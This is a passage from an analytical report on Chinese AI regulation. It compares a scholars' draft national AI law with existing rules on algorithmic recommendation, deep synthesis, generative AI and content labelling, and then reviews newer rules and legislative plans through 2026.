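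CAC calls the measures a normative document (规范性文件), which ranks below departmental rules, but they are much more detailed than Article 48. A mandatory national standard that took effect on the same day specifies how to make the labels.

The measures set a lower standard for invisible identifiers than the draft does. Under the measures, a provider must record in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the file) that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a content number. The measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. CAC explains that hiding identifiers in text, or adding watermarks to multimedia files, is still technically difficult or may raise companies' costs. Article 48 of the draft requires invisible identifiers and makes no exception for text. A chatbot's answer on a screen has no file to store metadata in, so a provider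 could find the draft's requirement hard to meet.

The measures also cover more of the people who handle the content. Platforms must check what users upload, app stores must check an app's labelling materials, and users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it. Article 48 gives none of them a specific duty to label or check content, although its ban on removing labels applies to everyone. In a February 2026 article, summarised in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the CAC official Yu Yonghe presents labelling as a way to establish what content is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. The platform checks make this possible once a file has left the service that made it.

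The measures are also more flexible in letting a user ask for content without a visible label, if the user agreement sets out the user's labelling duties and responsibility for using the content. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months. A film studio might use this option for its special effects. Article 48 has no such exception and prohibits any technical removal of labels. The measures prohibit only "malicious" (恶意) removal, but they extend the ban to forging labels and supplying tools for such acts.

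*AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Beijing Institute of Technology journal article on labelling duties, criticises the measures for overlapping responsibilities, inconsistent standards and a lack of remedies. If a platform wrongly marks a genuine video as AI-generated, neither the measures nor Article 48 gives the person who posted it a specific way to challenge the label.

### One AI-generated video under the three texts

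Suppose a user gives an online tool a photograph of a well-known doctor and receives a video in which the doctor appears to recommend a medicine. The user downloads the video and posts it on a short-video platform.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions require the tool's provider to add the technical label and, because the service generates a face that could mislead viewers, a prominent label. If the platform discovers that the video is synthetic and has no prominent label, Article 9 of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions requires the platform to add one before passing the video on. Neither rule specifies how the platform should identify synthetic videos.

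Article 48 of the draft would require the provider to add a visible identifier and a traceable invisible one. A platform that recommends videos by algorithm is an AI provider under the draft's definitions, but Article 48 does not make clear whether a user's uploaded video counts as content of the platform's own service.

The 2025 labelling measures deal with each stage. The provider must label the opening frame and the area around the player, make sure the downloaded file also has a visible label, and add the metadata. When the user posts the video, the platform must check it and add a notice that depends on what it finds:

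| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the video as AI-generated | The video is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares it | The video may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that the video is AI-generated |

In all three cases, the platform must also add its own name or code and a content number to the metadata.

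This system can still fail if someone records the video from a screen, crops out the label and posts the new file without declaring it. That person would break the measures, but viewers would see no warning if the platform detected no traces of AI. A watermark in the image might survive the recording, but the measures encourage watermarks without requiring them. Article 48 requires providers to ensure the "readability and security" of invisible identifiers, which a regulator could interpret as requiring something more durable than metadata.

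### What the draft leaves out

The draft would give the doctor in the video less protection before publication. Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires companies that offer face or voice editing to remind users that they must inform the person whose face or voice is edited and obtain separate consent. The draft has no equivalent. Its Article 74 requires a specific purpose and sufficient necessity for processing biometric information. The provider must block or delete AI-generated biometric information at the rights holder's request if someone misuses it or if it could identify a particular person. The doctor could make this request only after learning that the video exists.

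Other laws fill part of this gap. Cheng Ying, one of the drafters, notes that the Civil Code and the data laws already partly cover deepfakes and face recognition. The Civil Code generally prohibits making or using someone's likeness without consent. But under Article 14, users get a reminder while they are making the video, which the Civil Code's general right does not provide.

The draft also leaves out **real-name verification**. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require providers to verify users' identity, for example through a phone or identity card number, before letting them publish. This omission probably matters less, because the Cybersecurity Law already requires users to give their real identity to services that let them publish information online.

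If a provider discovers that someone has used its service to spread false information, the Provisions also require it to issue a correction, keep records and report to the authorities. Article 47 of the draft would require it to remove and report illegal content but not to tell the public that the content was false. People who had already seen the video of the doctor might never learn that it was fake. Article 71 would require organisations that use AI in online news to check that the news is accurate, but it does not cover ordinary users' posts.

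The largest group of omitted duties concerns ranking and user tags, the labels platforms attach to people to predict what they will like. The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions let users choose or delete their tags, and prohibit platforms from using keywords for illegal or harmful information as tags. They also prohibit fake accounts and likes, and the manipulation of search results and trending lists to influence public opinion. The draft reduces most of this to the transparency principle in Article 6. Article 73 prohibits users from manipulating opinion about goods and businesses with social bots (automated social media accounts), but it does not stop a platform from manipulating its own trending list.

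Cheng recommends that an AI law be broad rather than detailed (宜粗不宜细) and leave specific fields to other legislation. This is a good reason to omit the ranking rules, which suit news feeds but not self-driving cars or medical devices. It is a less convincing reason to omit the consent requirement for face and voice editing, which applies to many kinds of AI and would take only a sentence.

### What the draft adds

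Some of the draft's provisions have no counterpart in the three rules. The most important for AI developers is Article 24, on copyright. The Interim Measures prohibit providers from infringing intellectual property rights when they train a model, but do not specify when training on copyrighted work is lawful. Article 24 would let developers use such work without permission or payment if three conditions apply:

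- the use differs from the original purpose or function of the data
- it does not affect the normal use of the data
- it does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests

Cheng supports looser limits on copyrighted material because Chinese companies train most of their large models on foreign open-source datasets and struggle to obtain high-quality commercial and academic data at home. Article 24 still requires the developer to identify the source of the data "in a conspicuous manner", but does not explain how to do this when a training set contains millions of works. A developer could feasibly name each dataset, but perhaps not every author.

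Article 36 allows copyright or patent protection for AI-generated content that meets the usual legal conditions, based on how much the user contributed. The rights belong to the user unless the user and provider agree otherwise. A user who claims protection must disclose if AI generated most of the content.

Article 26 encourages AI companies to buy insurance, including cybersecurity and third-party liability cover, but does not require it. Under Article 44, an insurer could inspect a company's safety measures if the contract allows, and recommend improvements. It could also raise the premium or end the contract if the company failed to meet its safety responsibilities. Insurers would therefore have a financial reason to check safety alongside the regulator.

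Article 77 covers "general AI", which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields. This definition is broad enough to include a chatbot that can write, translate and program. Developers of general AI must use "value alignment", which means making a system act in line with human values, and other technical means to keep it safe. They must also assess its safety regularly and report the results to the regulator. Article 77 does not specify which values developers should use, whereas the Interim Measures require generative AI services to uphold core socialist values.

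## Whether the draft would replace the earlier rules

If the legislature adopted the draft by Zhang and colleagues as it stands, the three rules would stay in force. The draft mentions none of them, and its closing chapter contains definitions, exclusions and a blank starting date, but no repeal clause.

That omission alone is weak evidence of the drafters' intentions. Chinese laws usually list the earlier laws they replace, as the Civil Code's last article did with nine, but ministries normally revise or withdraw their own rules afterwards. The drafters' other writing is better evidence. Yang Jianjun argues that an AI law should remain broadly consistent with a group of existing texts, including the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions. A national law does not have to conform to a ministry's rule, so Yang presumably expected the Provisions to stay in force. Zhang Linghan's *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*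 (2024) recommends a "general provisions" style law (总则式), which would draw on China's earlier internet legislation and develop in stages. Zheng Zhifeng also wants the law to leave some questions open and refer to other legislation for the details.

### What would happen to existing duties

Under the Legislation Law, which governs how Chinese authorities make and rank legislation, a law overrides a departmental rule only where the two conflict, and the rest of the rule stays in force. A departmental rule also needs a basis in higher legislation before it can impose new duties on companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China's official text of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and a State Council regulation on internet services as their legal basis. The draft would not repeal any of these,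 so the Provisions would keep that basis.

The table applies these principles to five existing provisions.

| Existing provision | The draft | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Article 53 refers to filing under other "laws and regulations" | Continues, though a company could dispute the wording |
| Option to turn off personalised recommendations | Article 35 exempts "basic functions" | Probably continues, because the Personal Information Protection Law also requires it |
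| Reminder to obtain consent before editing someone's face | No equivalent | Continues |
| Ban on manipulating trending lists | No equivalent | Continues, with the existing small fines |
| Exception for users who ask for content without a visible label | Article 48 has no exception | Gives way where the content could confuse the public |

Personalised recommendation is the hardest case. A platform could argue that the newer AI law overrides the Personal Information Protection Law on this point. The two laws would have equal rank, but the Personal Information Protection Law is more specific. If it was unclear which applied, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would have to decide.

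Regulators could also reissue the three rules under the new law, separately or as one text. Article 60 of the draft allows departments to write implementing rules for their own fields, and Article 43 requires them to write rules on reporting major security incidents. When a law explicitly requires supporting rules, as Article 43 does, the Legislation Law normally gives the authorities one year from the date the law takes effect to write them. The draft does not require anyone to revise the three existing rules, so they could remain unchanged for much longer.

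### What a higher rank would add

The most visible change would be the size of the fines. The State Council lets ministries set new fines in departmental rules without special approval, up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a violation harms people's life and health or financial security. The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures set no fines of their own, although regulators can use other laws if a company breaks those too.

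Under Article 82 of the draft, a company that skipped its risk assessment would first receive a warning and an order to correct the problem, and would lose any illegal income. If it refused to comply, the regulator could fine it up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, a provincial or national regulator could fine it up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and could suspend the business. The managers responsible could face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan and a temporary ban from senior posts.

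The upper limit of 50 million yuan is 500 times the maximum in the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, but the Personal Information Protection Law already has almost the same series of penalties, with the same amounts. The draft's Article 82 does not specify whether the fixed sum or the percentage applies, or whether turnover means sales in China or worldwide. Article 93 allows regulators to reduce or waive penalties for companies that have an effective compliance system and cooperate.

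The larger fines would apply only to violations of the new law. A platform that manipulated its trending list would still face a fine of at most 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules, because the draft omits the ban on doing so. The draft omits many of the ranking rules, which would stay in force but become weaker relative to those in the new law.

Rank also matters in court. When a company challenges a regulator's decision, judges must apply national laws, but they only "refer to" (参照) departmental rules and can decline to follow one that conflicts with higher legislation. A filing duty would therefore be harder to challenge if it were in a national law.

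Licences also need a higher legal basis than a departmental rule. If enacted, the draft would rank high enough to create a general AI licence, but Article 49, which closely follows Article 23 of the Interim Measures, leaves that decision to other laws and administrative regulations. Article 75 goes somewhat further for self-driving cars, requiring "appropriate" licences for road tests, sale and transport services.

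Article 49 could complicate the filing review for generative AI services, which companies in practice complete before launch. A company could argue that the review is in effect a licence and that no law or administrative regulation requires it. If legislators wanted to keep the review, they would do better to write it into the law.

### Civil liability

The Legislation Law reserves the basic rules of civil law for national laws, so CAC could not have put Articles 85 to 90 of the draft into a departmental rule. At present, people harmed by AI mostly rely on the Civil Code, which generally requires them to prove that someone was at fault.

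Article 85 reverses the burden of proof for critical AI. If a hospital's diagnostic tool counted as critical AI and missed a patient's tumour, the provider would have to prove that it was not at fault. For ordinary AI, the provider is liable if it failed to meet its obligations under the law, so a missing risk assessment could help the patient's case. The draft does not specify whether a court could treat a tool as critical AI before regulators had designated it.

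Article 86 would make users liable for harm they cause through their own fault. Under Article 87, someone like the doctor in the fake medicine video could send the tool's provider a notice with initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider would have to forward the notice to the user and take steps such as blocking prompts or closing the account. If it acted too slowly, it would share liability for the additional harm. The Civil Code has a similar procedure for online platforms, so the main addition is that Article 87 would clearly cover AI services.

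Article 88 lets people harmed by a defective AI product claim compensation from its producer or seller. In serious cases, Article 89 lets them claim punitive damages if the responsible party knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing.

Under Article 90, a company that builds on someone else's foundation model is liable for its own violations. The model's provider shares liability only if it knew or should have known about the illegal activity and failed to act. The two sides must also sign a contract covering permitted uses, risks and liability. Cheng Ying criticises current legislation for placing responsibility on service providers that have little control over the technology. Article 90 only partly addresses this criticism, because a small company would still carry most of the liability and might have to accept a contract written by a much larger provider.

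### Overlapping supervision

Some supporters of a national AI law say it could also end overlapping supervision. Model assessments and ethics reviews already overlap, and Cheng wants the law to create a single system for both and clearly identify the responsible regulator. Cheng also proposes simpler filing for small companies, arguing that they often know little about the current rules and that treating every company the same can give large ones an advantage.

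Zhou Hui uses the expression "nine dragons controlling the water" (九龙治水) for having too many authorities in charge of the same matter. The CASS model law that Zhou's group wrote would give the main responsibilities to one AI authority. Xu and Zhang Limei also list uncertainty about who regulates AI among the five main problems of Chinese AI legislation.

The scholars' draft leaves unclear which body would coordinate AI supervision. Article 58 creates a national coordination mechanism, but does not name the body that would run it or give the mechanism power to settle disputes. Under Article 59, State Council departments each supervise AI within their own areas, and the draft calls all of them "main oversight departments for AI". Article 60 allows those departments to write rules, organise risk assessments and investigate violations in their own industries. The draft does not mention the Cyberspace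 Administration of China (CAC), which leads on the three earlier rules. The Personal Information Protection Law also divides supervision between departments, but it names CAC as the coordinator.

The draft could reduce duplication in the long run but might increase it at first. Its coordination mechanism would guide common rules on ethics reviews, grading and the security of critical AI. Article 64 promotes mutual recognition of assessment results, so a company might need only one test to satisfy two regulators, but it does not require regulators to accept each other's results. While the three earlier rules remained in force, the new risk assessment under Article 42 would add to the existing ones until regulators merged them.

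### The case for making narrow rules first

Some experts would rather wait before passing a unified AI law. In Chen's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), a July Legal Daily interview with Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University, Zhi favours "small, fast and flexible" (小快灵) legislation on urgent problems first, and a unified law when conditions are ready. Zhi argues that AI's uses differ so much that a broad law could become a collection of empty principles, and that court cases and local laws can supply experience for a better one.

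Zhi would base the timing on how well legislators understand AI's development, its use in industry and the performance of current regulation. These conditions are reasonable but open-ended, because AI keeps changing and someone could argue in any year that legislators do not yet understand it well enough.

However, Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years include improving algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment, and raising them "at the right time" from departmental rules to a higher legal level. The State Council could do this through an administrative regulation without waiting for a full AI law. Zhi's main disagreement with the scholars' draft is therefore about timing.

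Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting, now also describes step-by-step regulation as a strength. Zhang's *Progressive AI regulation* (April 2026) explains how each rule responded to a specific problem and built on the one before. Zhang writes that effective governance "may depend less on a unified grand design" than on the ability to respond to new risks, but still calls this approach a transition towards a more comprehensive, higher-level legal framework.

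The best argument for narrow rules is that regulators can make them quickly. CAC published draft measures on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025, and the final version took effect less than seven months later, on 15 July 2026. By contrast, as Zheng notes, the State Council's legislative plan of June 2023 included preparations to send an AI bill to the legislature. More than three years later, the legislature still has no such bill.

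### New rules since the draft

The measures on human-like AI show how much regulators can do with existing tools. They cover services, such as AI companions, that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service and work assistants are exempt if they do not involve such interaction. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five agencies, including CAC, issued the measures.

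The final text reuses the existing algorithm filing system. In the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 26 requires providers to make, update and cancel algorithm filings under the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions. It adds a yearly check of the filing materials by the cyberspace authorities. The article does not repeat the public-opinion test, so it is slightly unclear whether every provider must file or only those that meet the test in those Provisions.

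The measures also give exact figures, while the scholars' draft defines critical AI without them. Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches a service, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must send the report to the provincial CAC office, whereas Article 42 of the draft lets most companies keep their reports. Under Article 25, app stores must check a service's assessment and filing.

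But a narrow rule still has a low legal rank. The measures' highest fines match the State Council's limits of 100,000 yuan in general and 200,000 yuan where a violation has harmed someone's life or health. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, the lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) point out that the regulators had to rely on other laws because China has no AI statute. The consultation version cited eight laws and regulations, from the Civil Code to the rules protecting minors online.

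Ten departments also issued ethics review measures in April 2026, and the CAC has proposed a rule on digital humans (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*). A company offering an AI companion may now need an algorithm filing, a security assessment and an ethics review, so the duplication that Cheng described in 2024 remains a risk.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, gives some AI provisions the rank of law. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical standards and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Zhi considers these provisions a firm legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. However, they mostly set tasks for the state and do not make algorithm filing a duty under national law.

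The legislature is also considering rules for self-driving cars. People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026) describes an August bill to revise the Road Traffic Safety Law. The cars would have to pass a test on following traffic rules and be registered before using public roads, and the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations. The bill is more specific than Article 75 of the scholars' draft and follows Cheng's advice to leave such details to sector laws.

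瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) reports that Jiangsu, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had begun formal review of local AI laws, and that Guangzhou's was approaching a third reading. These bills combine model assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling. They could affect the dispute over Article 53 of the scholars' draft, because even the narrow reading of that article includes local regulations. If a local regulation required algorithm filing, that duty would fall under Article 53 in the area concerned.

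### Progress towards an official AI law

On 11 May 2026, the State Council and the Standing Committee published legislative plans that included AI. As Chen quotes the plans, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI, while the Standing Committee more cautiously called for the responsible bodies to carry out research and drafting, with review depending on progress.

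The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, has since repeated the commitment. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported on 31 July that the agency would speed up work on an AI law. According to 覃's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), the agency's Wang Ruomeng promised faster progress on "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation on 3 November. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The government seems to be pursuing both a general law and narrower ones.

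Scholars are still producing their own proposals. In October 2026, four institutes, three of them at Zhejiang University, released "version 1.0" of a draft AI law. 财新网's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) cites scholars who say the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small businesses. Cheng had raised two of these problems, duplication and the burden on small companies, more than two years earlier. The draft also deals with questions such as who is responsible when a language model gives a wrong answer.

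None of these proposals has official status. Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026), a report on preparations for the Standing Committee's November session, lists bills on water, Antarctica and cross-border corruption, but no AI law. Its only AI item is an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published a draft of a national AI law.
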